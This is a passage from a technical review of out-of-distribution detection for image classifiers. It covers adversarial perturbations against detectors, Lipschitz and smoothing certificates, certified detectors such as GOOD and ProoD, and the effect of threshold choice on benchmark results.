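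*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent the collapse. Preserving more information wasn't always better, since forcing a network trained on plain handwritten digits to represent colour made it perform worse on coloured digits.

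## Keeping decisions stable under small perturbations

Distance-preserving training limits how much a feature map can stretch or shrink distances. The limit on stretching, the Lipschitz constant, bounds how far a small change to the input can move a distance score. If the constant is large, someone may be able to reverse the detector's decision with a change too small to see.

### How far small changes move the scores

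In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) altered both normal and OOD images to push the score in the wrong direction. They changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The table shows their results with CIFAR-10 as normal data, averaged over six OOD datasets. Misses are counted at thresholds that accept 95% of normal images.

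| Detector | Misses, unaltered | Misses, altered | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.0% | 89.8% | 0.885 | 0.325 |
| Outlier Exposure | 4.5% | over 99.9% | 0.985 | 0.251 |
| ALOE | 5.5% | 54.0% | 0.983 | 0.913 |

An AUROC of 0.325 means that the detector usually scored the altered OOD images as more normal than the altered normal ones. With traffic signs as normal data, the share of OOD images that the Mahalanobis detector missed rose from 1.3% to 100%. The altered normal images have larger distances, so the threshold that accepts 95% of them is higher than it would be for unaltered images. If the threshold were fixed in advance, some of the errors would be false alarms rather than misses.

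The other two detectors use the classifier's confidence, not distance. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of OOD images. ALOE, proposed by Chen and colleagues, does the same with altered OOD images and also trains on altered normal ones. It was the most robust, but with CIFAR-100 as normal data it still missed 92% of altered OOD images.

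*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested a much stronger network, a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Fort altered only the OOD images, 128 photographs from CIFAR-10, again changing each pixel value by at most 1/255.

| Score | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
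| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |

Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. In a separate test at lower resolution, the altered images reduced the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance to about 0.55 for each network alone and to 0.687 for the average. With the relative distance, the average still had an AUROC of 0.786. The advantage of the relative distance was much smaller when the OOD images were house numbers. Its AUROC fell to 0.432, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.345.

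The resolution at which the image was changed made the largest difference. The transformer enlarges each 32 × 32 image to 384 × 384 pixels, and the results in the table come from changes to the enlarged image. When Fort allowed changes only to the original small image, the Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of 0.931. This figure is more relevant if an adversary can change only the original image, but less so for the many real systems that receive large photographs.

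These results come from only one search for harmful changes, and a better search might do more damage. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) found that ACET and ATOM, two earlier detectors trained on altered OOD images, were much less robust than published results had suggested. When ACET was retrained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC against house numbers fell from 0.993 to 0.046 if pixel values could change by up to 0.01, or about 2.5/255. A year earlier, a test with changes of the same size had left ACET at 0.880, though with a different network and different training images.

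### A certificate from the Lipschitz constant

A proof avoids this problem because it covers every possible change up to a stated size. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the proof has two steps.

1. Suppose the feature vector moves from z to z′, a distance of m. If k stored vectors lie within r of z, the same k vectors lie within r + m of z′. The k-th neighbour distance therefore rises by at most m. Exchanging z and z′ shows that it also falls by at most m.
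2. If the feature map has Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by a distance of ε moves the feature vector by at most Lε. The score therefore changes by at most Lε.

An input with a score s above the threshold t stays flagged under every change smaller than

(s − t)/L.

By the same argument, an accepted input stays accepted under every change up to (t − s)/L.

For the input at (5, 6) in the first section's example, s − t is 3.5, so with L = 1 the certificate covers all changes smaller than 3.5. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, each treated as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 1/255 moves the image by √3,072/255, or about 0.22. The certificate therefore covers changes of up to 16/255 in every value at once.

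If L = 1,000, the certificate covers only changes smaller than 0.0035. The smallest possible change to a stored image, altering a single pixel value by 1/255, is about 0.0039, so the certificate does not cover any actual alteration, although the detector may still be stable.

Rescaling the features doesn't help, because it changes s and t by the same factor as L.

For the Mahalanobis distance, the argument works with the unsquared distance. A movement of m in feature space changes this distance by at most m/√λ, where λ is the smallest variance in any direction. The bound holds for the distance to every class mean and therefore also for the smallest of these distances. If s and t are the squared score and squared threshold, a flagged input stays flagged under every change smaller than

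(√s − √t) × √λ / L.

With 512 features, the chi-squared threshold of 566 corresponds to an unsquared distance of 23.8. Suppose an OOD input has a squared score of 900, or 30 unsquared, and the smallest variance is 0.001, which has a square root of about 0.032. The unsquared score is 6.2 above the threshold, so the certified perturbation size is 6.2 × 0.032, or about 0.2, for L = 1 and about 0.0002 for L = 1,000.

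Directions with little variance were often the most useful for detecting OOD inputs, but they also make the certificate small. Adding a constant to every variance enlarges the certificate but may make such inputs harder to detect. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which did better in Fort's main test, is a difference of two squared distances, so this bound does not apply to it directly.

### Finding the Lipschitz constant

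The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' constants, but the true constant can be far smaller. Suppose one layer multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to avoid this looseness by building each layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate vectors without stretching them. The whole network then has L ≤ 1, and a certificate requires only one ordinary run.

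Their comparison of two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph shows that a large score does not guarantee a stable decision. In a standard network, the best class led the runner-up by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image erased the lead. A network with L ≤ 1 was certified to keep its decision on the same photograph under any change smaller than about 0.24.

Three details can invalidate a certificate:

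- **Attention layers**, on which transformers depend, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for changes as large as those that convolutional networks can handle.
- **Dividing features by their length**, as the nearest-neighbour detector and Mahalanobis++ do, can stretch distances between short vectors enormously. For vectors of length at least ρ, the factor is at most 1/ρ, so a certificate needs a lower limit on length.
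- **The software may underestimate L.** A common method for computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes every certificate too large. Brau and colleagues cite a formal check of one widely used certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits against changes that did in fact alter the network's answers.

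### Raising a calibrated threshold

Ordinary calibration guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate for unaltered normal inputs. Raising the calibrated threshold from t to t + Lε extends this guarantee to normal inputs that someone has changed by up to ε. An altered input can score above t + Lε only if the original scored above t, and calibration already limits how often that happens. The guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the network, the threshold and the calibration set.

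Raising the threshold from t to t + Lε causes additional misses, because OOD inputs with scores between those values now pass unaltered. If the adversary can also alter OOD inputs by up to ε, those with original scores up to t + 2Lε may pass.

For example, suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow the same curve shifted up by 3. The last column assumes that every alteration lowers the score by the full Lε.

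| Lε | Threshold | False alarms, unaltered inputs | Misses, unaltered OOD inputs | Misses, altered OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 1.6% | 20% | 36% |
| 1 | 2.64 | 0.4% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 3.64 | 0.01% | 74% | 99.6% |

If the builder kept the original threshold, up to 13% of altered normal inputs could trigger false alarms at Lε = 0.5, and up to 26% at Lε = 1. With L = 1,000, even changes of 0.001 give Lε = 1. The builder has to raise the threshold by the bound, so a loose bound on L raises it as much as an actually unstable network would.

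The closest published method, by Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), is for classification. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* uses networks with a known Lipschitz constant to compute sets of possible labels that stay valid under perturbation. They report smaller sets and less computation than earlier methods, including on ImageNet. They also bound how far the guarantee of ordinary conformal sets can deteriorate, for all sizes of perturbation at once. If a distance detector's threshold t is not raised, the corresponding bound on its false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that score above t − Lε.

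### Certified detectors: CCU, GOOD and ProoD

The best-known certified OOD detectors use the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. With these detectors, this confidence provably stays low near a given OOD input.

*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) derives its guarantee from distances. Its method, CCU, models the densities of in-distribution and OOD images as mixtures of Gaussians, using a Mahalanobis-type distance between pixel values. It fits the OOD mixture to a large collection of general images. Where the OOD density is much higher than the in-distribution density, CCU gives nearly equal probability to every class.

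They prove two results. The first gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class gets a probability above (1 + η)/M, where M is the number of classes and η is a small number that the builder chooses. It requires the OOD Gaussians to be wider than the normal ones, so that the normal density falls faster with distance. The second limits the confidence within a distance R of an input. It moves the input R closer to every normal centre and R further from every OOD centre, which is the worst case that the triangle inequality allows. If b is the resulting ratio of normal to OOD density, and the two kinds of input are equally common, the confidence is at most

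(1/M) × (1 + Mb)/(1 + b).

With ten classes and b = 0.01, this is 10.9%, barely above the 10% of a uniform guess.

CCU's guarantee is useful for noise images and other inputs far from the normal data, but not for photographs from a related dataset, which are too close to that data in pixel distance. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that CCU's guarantees became vacuous when every pixel value could change by a small fixed amount.

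GOOD bounds the network's confidence instead of using distance. It replaces each pixel value with an interval and computes an interval for every number in the network. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − 3b lies between 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The intervals at the last layer give an upper bound on the confidence, and training makes this bound small on a large set of OOD images. The method computes intervals without accounting for dependencies between numbers, so if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it puts a − a between −0.2 and 0.2 instead of at zero. These errors accumulate over many layers, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks.

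ProoD, the detector of Meinke and colleagues, applies the interval method only to a small separate network that estimates the probability q that an input is normal. An ordinary classifier of any design provides the class probabilities. For K classes, the combined probability of a class is

q × (classifier's probability) + (1 − q)/K.

If the intervals keep q below 0.2 around an OOD image and there are ten classes, the combined confidence stays below 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, regardless of the classifier's output. ProoD's confidence also provably approaches 1/K for K classes as an image is scaled up indefinitely, under a condition that held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

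The table compares the detectors when CIFAR-10 is the normal data, CIFAR-100 is the OOD data, and each pixel value can change by up to 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated from the proven upper bound on confidence around each OOD image and the confidence on each unaltered normal image. GOOD-80 applies the bound to the easiest 80% of OOD training images, and GOOD-100 applies it to all of them.

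| Detector | Classification accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCU | 91.6% | 0.930 | 0 |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.542 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.461 |

The first three results come from Bitterwolf and colleagues and the last from Meinke and colleagues, who used a different classifier and different OOD training images. These guarantees are weak for near-OOD images, because a random score that doesn't depend on the input would have an AUROC of 0.5 under any perturbation. Results are better when the datasets differ more. With house numbers as normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, GOOD-100 had an AUROC of 0.997 and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981, even for changes of 0.03. With photographs of animals as normal data, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was 0.575 against flowers and 0.674 against aircraft.

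*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that certified detectors cannot match networks trained on altered images when pixel values can change by 8/255. Those networks have no proof of robustness, and the experience with ACET and ATOM is a reason to treat their measured robustness with caution.

### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing can provide a certificate for any network, including a transformer. The builder adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and runs the detector on each copy. Let v be the probability that the detector flags a noisy copy. The smoothed detector flags the input if v is above one half.

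The quantity Φ⁻¹(v), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ whatever the original detector does. It is zero when v is one half, so a flagged input stays flagged under every change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(v).

With σ = 0.25 and v = 0.95, σΦ⁻¹(v) is 0.41. The original detector may use a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance. The builder can also calibrate a threshold on Φ⁻¹(v) and raise it by ε/σ.

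The builder has to estimate v, so the certificate holds only with high probability. If the detector flags all of 1,000 noisy copies, the builder can conclude with 99.9% confidence that v is at least 0.993, which gives a certified size of 0.62. A larger certified size requires more copies or more noise.

Noise also makes normal images look unlike the training data, so their distances may rise along with those of OOD images. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) therefore uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before the detector processes it. Meinke and colleagues report that earlier smoothed detectors based on another kind of uncertainty estimate did clearly worse than the best detectors, even on unaltered images.

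### How large a certified model can be

A few years ago, most networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound had at most about 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with L ≤ 1 and up to two billion parameters. These networks don't use attention or convolutions. They mix information between parts of an image by shifting features sideways, which cannot stretch distances. The table shows the share of images that the largest networks classified correctly, and the share whose correct label also provably stayed the same under changes of the stated size.

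| Dataset | Size of change | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 result covers every alteration of the size Chen and colleagues used, which moves an image by at most 0.22. Larger images are harder to cover because the same change per pixel value adds up over more values. Fort's test allowed every value of a 384 × 384 colour image to change by 1/255, which moves the image by up to 2.6.

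These certificates concern class labels. Measuring nearest-neighbour distances on the features of such a network could immediately give a detector a certificate of s − t. But a small L does not show that novel inputs score well above the threshold, since a detector that compares raw pixels also has L = 1. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains a network with L ≤ 1 to approximate the distance to the edge of the normal region, which gives certificates without storing the training vectors. In its tests on tabular data, no method was best on every dataset.

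Other recent work certifies the detection of inputs altered to mislead the classifier, which ordinary OOD detectors detect poorly. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 7.1% of such images at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's margin, the lead of its best class over the runner-up. If a change of at most ε flips the label, the new margin is at most √2 × Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's output scores. Rejecting every input with a margin at or below this bound therefore catches every such alteration.

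For ordinary pre-trained networks, the known bounds on L are so large that this rule would reject almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L near each input, which gives a proof for only some inputs. On CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every successful alteration tested, with a proof for 62% to 82% of them. But for changes of up to 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. This fell to 32.2% when the classifier had been trained on altered images.

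This guarantee does not cover novel inputs. An unaltered photograph of an unfamiliar object can have a large margin, and the rule then accepts it.

None of these methods certifies a useful limit on how often a detector misses novel inputs at a fixed threshold. A guaranteed AUROC averages over all thresholds. Meinke and colleagues found that no detector available in 2021, including their own, could guarantee a non-trivial limit on misses of altered OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. Such a limit would also apply only to the OOD datasets tested.

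A detection guarantee for all OOD inputs again requires a gap between normal and OOD data. If the features of every OOD input lie more than τ from all normal features, changes of up to ε reduce that distance by at most Lε. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 therefore catches every altered OOD input if its threshold is at most τ − Lε. To ensure that such changes do not raise the false-alarm rate either, the threshold must be at least t + Lε, where t is the ordinary calibrated threshold. Both guarantees can hold at once only if τ is at least t + 2Lε, and τ cannot be determined from normal data.

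## How thresholds are chosen in practice and how they fare

A deployed detector needs a threshold, but guarantees about misses depend on a gap τ that cannot be determined from normal data. Most research papers leave the choice of threshold to whoever deploys the detector, and compare detectors with measures that don't require a threshold to be fixed before the test. The few studies that fixed thresholds first report less favourable results than the usual benchmarks.

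### The benchmark routine

Researchers typically train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and use several others as OOD data. They score the normal test images and the images from each OOD dataset, compute an AUROC and an FPR95 for the normal images against each OOD dataset, and average the results over the OOD datasets. Every paper that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reviewed reported the AUROC.

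*What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection in graphs, describes AUROC and FPR95 as independent of the threshold because neither requires choosing one. FPR95 does use a threshold, but researchers compute it from the same normal test scores they use for evaluation. The results tables therefore don't show how a threshold fixed in advance performs on new data.

For normal data, this makes little difference if the test set is large. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on 10,000 separate normal images would have a true false-alarm rate between about 4.6% and 5.4% in 95% of cases. FPR95 is then a fair estimate of the share of inputs a calibrated threshold would miss on the same OOD datasets, as long as the normal data do not change.

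Setting the threshold from OOD test scores is much less realistic. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses the largest threshold that flags at least 95% of the anomalous scores, which nobody could compute before the anomalies occurred. On its harder anomalies, which detector is best also depends on whether the metric is AUROC, FPR95 or the delay before detection.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared three ways of setting the threshold for two detectors trained on CIFAR-10: ODIN, which uses the classifier's confidence, and SNGP, the distance-preserving network. The first sets the threshold so that the false-alarm and miss rates are equal on the OOD dataset under test. The second accepts 95% of normal images. The third makes the two error rates equal on CIFAR-100, which they kept out of the final test. Each pair of figures in the table gives false alarms first, then misses.

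| Detector | OOD images | Tailored to these OOD images | Accepts 95% of normal images | Set with CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | TinyImageNet | 4.7%, 4.7% | 5%, 4.3% | 19.6%, 0.5% |
| ODIN | House numbers | 18.5%, 18.5% | 5%, 50.9% | 19.6%, 17.0% |
| SNGP | TinyImageNet | 8.4%, 8.4% | 5%, 14.1% | 16.2%, 3.2% |
| SNGP | House numbers | 5.0%, 5.0% | 5%, 5.0% | 16.2%, 0.8% |

The tailored results for ODIN require two different thresholds, and a deployed detector can have only one. Using CIFAR-100 to set the threshold reduces misses on both datasets, because CIFAR-100 images are hard to distinguish from normal ones and so lower the threshold. But ODIN then flags almost one in five normal images.

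### Tuning the score

Tuning the score can change how inputs are ranked, for instance through the number of neighbours k, the choice of layers or the weight of each layer, while changing the threshold does not. A builder can tune the score on OOD examples and keep the false-alarm guarantee by calibrating the threshold on separate normal data. However, a test on the same kind of OOD data then measures how well the detector catches the kinds of novelty it was tuned on.

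Lee and colleagues tuned their Mahalanobis detector on a validation set of 1,000 images from each pair of normal and OOD datasets. They used these images to choose how much to alter each input and how to weight the layers, taking the weights from a logistic regression trained to separate normal images from OOD ones. Because a builder may have no OOD images, they also tuned the detector on normal images altered by FGSM, an attack that moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

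The table shows the share of OOD images caught by the detector with a ResNet classifier. All thresholds accept 95% of normal images.

| Normal data | OOD data | Tuned on the same OOD dataset | Tuned on altered normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |
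| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 94.1% |

The threshold rule is the same in both columns, so the differences come entirely from tuning the score. Lee and colleagues state that their detector maintains its performance when tuned without OOD images, which is true in the first row but not in the fifth. They also state that it still outperforms ODIN tuned on OOD images, which is true in 15 of their 18 comparisons. In the other three, the OOD images are house numbers.

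A nearest-neighbour detector has less to tune. When Sun and colleagues stored 1% of the ImageNet training vectors and reduced k from 1,000 to 10 accordingly, the average share of OOD images missed rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. Dividing the features by their length mattered far more, reducing misses by 61 percentage points. They measured this improvement on the same OOD datasets they used for their final results, so test data can influence the design of even a detector with a single adjustable number.

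### One threshold against several kinds of novelty

Sun and colleagues' 2022 results show that a threshold's miss rate is hard to predict from its 95% acceptance rate. The table gives the share of OOD images missed when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. The last column is for a network trained with supervised contrastive learning.

| OOD images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours, contrastive training |
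|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| House numbers | 9.2% | 28.0% | 2.4% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% | 8.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.7% | 18.5% | 1.8% |
| Places365 (places) | 83.5% | 47.8% | 23.0% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% | 11.1% |

Each detector uses the same threshold throughout its column. The Mahalanobis detector misses more than eight in ten novel images from Places365, though a builder who had tested it only on iSUN and house numbers would expect it to miss fewer than one in ten. With ImageNet as normal data, it missed 97.0% of the photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, while flagging images at random would have missed 95%.

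More recent results are less extreme but still uneven. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) retested the nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.925 against house numbers and 0.916 against Places365. In the ordinary network that Sun and colleagues used, the corresponding figures were 0.955 and 0.899. If the ROC curve is concave, an AUROC of 0.916 means that a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate misses at least 12% of the Places365 images. On ImageNet, the average AUROC was 0.715 for near-OOD datasets and 0.899 for far-OOD ones.

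The Mahalanobis detector failed on ImageNet partly because of the features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that normalising them, as Mahalanobis++ does, resolves much of the problem.

### Thresholds tested on unforeseen threats

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether a threshold tuned on one set of problems works on another. Their monitors flag predictions that are likely to be wrong, whether or not the input is OOD. They should therefore flag a normal photograph that the classifier mislabels but pass a blurred one that it still labels correctly.

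They built 24 monitors by combining three image datasets, two networks and four scores, one of which was the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer before classification. Each monitor faced nine threats:

- three datasets of unfamiliar classes;
- three changes to familiar images, namely extra brightness, pixelation and blur;
- three attacks that alter images to mislead the classifier.

Dang and colleagues used each threat in turn as the target, which gave 216 cases. In each case, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of examples and tested it on other normal images and other images of the target threat.

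| Examples used to tune the threshold | What the builder would have to know |
|---|---|
| Normal images | Nothing about threats |
| Normal images and the target threat | The threat that will occur |
| Normal images and the other eight threats | Some generic threats |
| Normal images and all nine threats | Generic threats, including the right one |

Even the first set contains images that should be flagged, because the classifier mislabels some normal images. Tuning the threshold on this set requires the correct labels, whereas ordinary calibration needs only the scores of normal inputs.

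Tuning also requires a measure to maximise. Dang and colleagues began with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that the monitor catches. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold flagged every test image. This can happen when most tuning examples are errors. If 90% are errors, flagging everything makes 90% of flags correct and catches every error, which gives an F1 of 0.95. They fixed this by repeating examples from the rarer group, errors or non-errors, until the two groups were roughly equal in size.

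They also tried the g-mean, the square root of the share of errors caught times the share of correct predictions accepted. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the g-mean is √(0.60 × 0.95) = 0.75 at a threshold of 1.5 and √(1 × 0.75) = 0.87 at 0.65, so the lower threshold scores better despite its 25% false alarms. This is true however rare OOD inputs are, whereas the cost formula gave a threshold of 2.0 when one input in a thousand was OOD.

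Thresholds tuned on the target threat did best, so monitors did worse against unforeseen threats than against known ones. But adding the target to a tuning set that already contained the other eight threats made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues explain that the other threats' examples dilute the target's.

Setting the threshold with generic threats worked better than using normal images alone when the threshold maximised the balanced F1, but worse when it maximised the g-mean. When Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each approach, normal images with the g-mean scored higher on g-mean, and F1 did not differ significantly. They recommend tuning on normal data alone when builders don't know which threats to expect.

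One example, a Mahalanobis monitor facing FGSM attacks, suggests why generic threats can lead to poor thresholds. Some distorted images lie far from the training data but the classifier still labels them correctly, while some subtle attacks cause errors at very small distances. Mixing these cases spreads out the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions. The F1 threshold then ends up too low, in order to catch the errors at small distances, and the g-mean threshold ends up too high, in order to accept the correct predictions at large ones.

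The conventional threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions, did worse than the g-mean threshold on both F1 and g-mean with every tuning set. It raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer errors, which may suit users who encounter few errors.

The statistical tests compare ranks, so they show which approach tended to do better but not by how much. The 216 cases are not independent because they reuse the same 24 monitors, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence. Still, the advantage of knowing the threat fits the theory, since the best threshold depends on the distribution of OOD scores.

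### Thresholds in industrial inspection

Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi found a similar dependence in *The Threshold Paradox*, using MVTec AD, a benchmark of product photographs in 15 categories. They report that most defect-detection methods set their threshold using the labels of the test images. They tuned a detector's threshold on some of the defective images and then tested the detector on all of them, to imitate a factory that has seen only some of its possible defects.

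With 10% of the defects available for tuning the threshold, the detector missed 30 of 92 defective pieces of leather and about 58 of 119 defective screws. Leaving out whole types of defect could be worse. With a threshold tuned on every type of tile damage, the detector caught every defect, but when the tuning left out two related types of surface damage, it missed 28 of 30 defective tiles.

Cools and colleagues then set thresholds using only normal training images. The accuracy of Dinomaly, a leading detector, fell from 98% to 79%. It caught almost every defect, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. They found that its training images scored systematically lower than new normal images. PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour detector that compares parts of images, had the same problem because its stored vectors come from the training images. Setting the threshold on a separate calibration set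 prevents this problem.

Cools and colleagues' own detector extends Dinomaly and reached 95% accuracy. They trained it on 75% of the normal images, used the rest to estimate a smooth distribution of normal scores, and set the threshold at the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. They credit the result to an added component that reconstructs the image, but the separate calibration images probably helped too.

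The test labels were also unreliable. Some images labelled as good showed visible defects, including a crack in a hazelnut and misaligned teeth on a zip. Tuning a threshold to match those labels would favour values that let such defects through.

### A metric that depends on the threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a metric that penalises detectors whose errors change quickly with the threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold. Their metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), is the average of the areas under these two plots. A detector that gives every normal input a score of 0 and every OOD input a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0, and a score that does not distinguish normal inputs from OOD inputs has an AUTC of 0.5.

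The area under the false-alarm plot equals the average normal score, and the area under the miss plot equals 1 minus the average OOD score. The metric therefore simplifies to

AUTC = (1 + average normal score − average OOD score) / 2.

The table compares two of the simulated detectors in their paper, which have the same AUROC.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.955 | 0.955 |
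| Average normal score | 0.009 | 0.174 |
| Average OOD score | 0.144 | 0.797 |
| AUTC | 0.432 | 0.188 |
| Misses at 5% false alarms | 30.5% | 26.0% |

Detector A gives most normal and OOD inputs a score near zero, so a threshold slightly too low flags many normal inputs, and one slightly too high misses many OOD inputs. Detector B has a wider range of reasonable thresholds. Unlike AUROC, AUTC reflects this difference.

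However, the width of that range depends on the units of the score. Taking the square root of every score and of the threshold would change detector A's AUTC but none of its decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. The sensitivity is a particular problem for distances, which have no upper limit and would first have to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A threshold set at a quantile of calibration scores adjusts automatically to any such change. When both thresholds are set this way, the detectors' miss rates differ by only 4.5 percentage points.

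Their advice on testing is more widely useful than the metric. They recommend choosing one threshold from normal data, or from OOD data not used in the final test, and using it for every OOD dataset.

### Tuning without given OOD data

Mondal and colleagues address the tuning of the score when no OOD data are available. Their method uses some of the normal classes as a substitute:

1. Remove a few classes from the training set and train a new classifier on the rest.
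2. Treat images from the removed classes as OOD, and measure how well the detector separates them from images of the remaining classes.
3. Repeat with other random choices of classes, and search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC.
4. Choose how many classes to remove by checking the settings on newly drawn samples.
5. Use the chosen settings with the original classifier, which was trained on all the classes.

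For CIFAR-10, this meant removing one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number, which required 50 extra classifiers. Each experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation, but Mondal and colleagues note that the method would take a lot of computation for large language models.

Mondal and colleagues tuned five detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector has one setting, k. The others, ReAct, ASH, VRA and PLF, reshape the network's features before computing a score that isn't a distance. ReAct and ASH have one setting each, VRA has three and PLF has seven. For comparison, they also tuned every detector on images of random noise and on normal images altered by FGSM. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs.

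| Detector | Normal data | OOD data | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered images | Tuned on removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Nearest neighbours | ImageNet (ResNet-50) | iNaturalist | 0.638 | 0.864 | 0.860 |
| VRA | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.611 | 0.751 | 0.774 |
| PLF | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.787 |
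| ASH | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 0.787 | 0.831 | 0.738 |

Tuning on the removed classes helped VRA and PLF most, giving each detector its best AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A detector with more settings can fit the peculiarities of noise images, which look nothing like the photographs it will later be used on. For nearest neighbours, the choice of tuning data hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, but tuning on noise made detection much worse on ImageNet.

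Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with the OpenOOD benchmark, which tunes detectors on a supplied set of OOD images. For nearest neighbours, the average AUROCs differed by less than 0.004 in seven of eight comparisons. For near-OOD data on CIFAR-10, PLF's AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.868, while ASH's rose from 0.753 to 0.780.

Using removed classes to set the threshold gives no guarantee for real novel inputs. The method relies on the conjecture that the boundary between removed and remaining classes resembles the boundary between normal and OOD data. The removed classes come from the same collection of photographs as the others, so they resemble images of an unfamiliar kind of animal more than images from a broken camera. If future OOD inputs came from the same distribution as the removed classes, a builder could also use those classes to estimate the miss rate, but the builder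 cannot verify that condition from normal data.

The method also does not set a threshold. Mondal and colleagues tune for AUROC, so the builder still has to calibrate a threshold for the final detector on the original network. A threshold found on one of the extra classifiers would not apply to the original network, because each classifier has different features.

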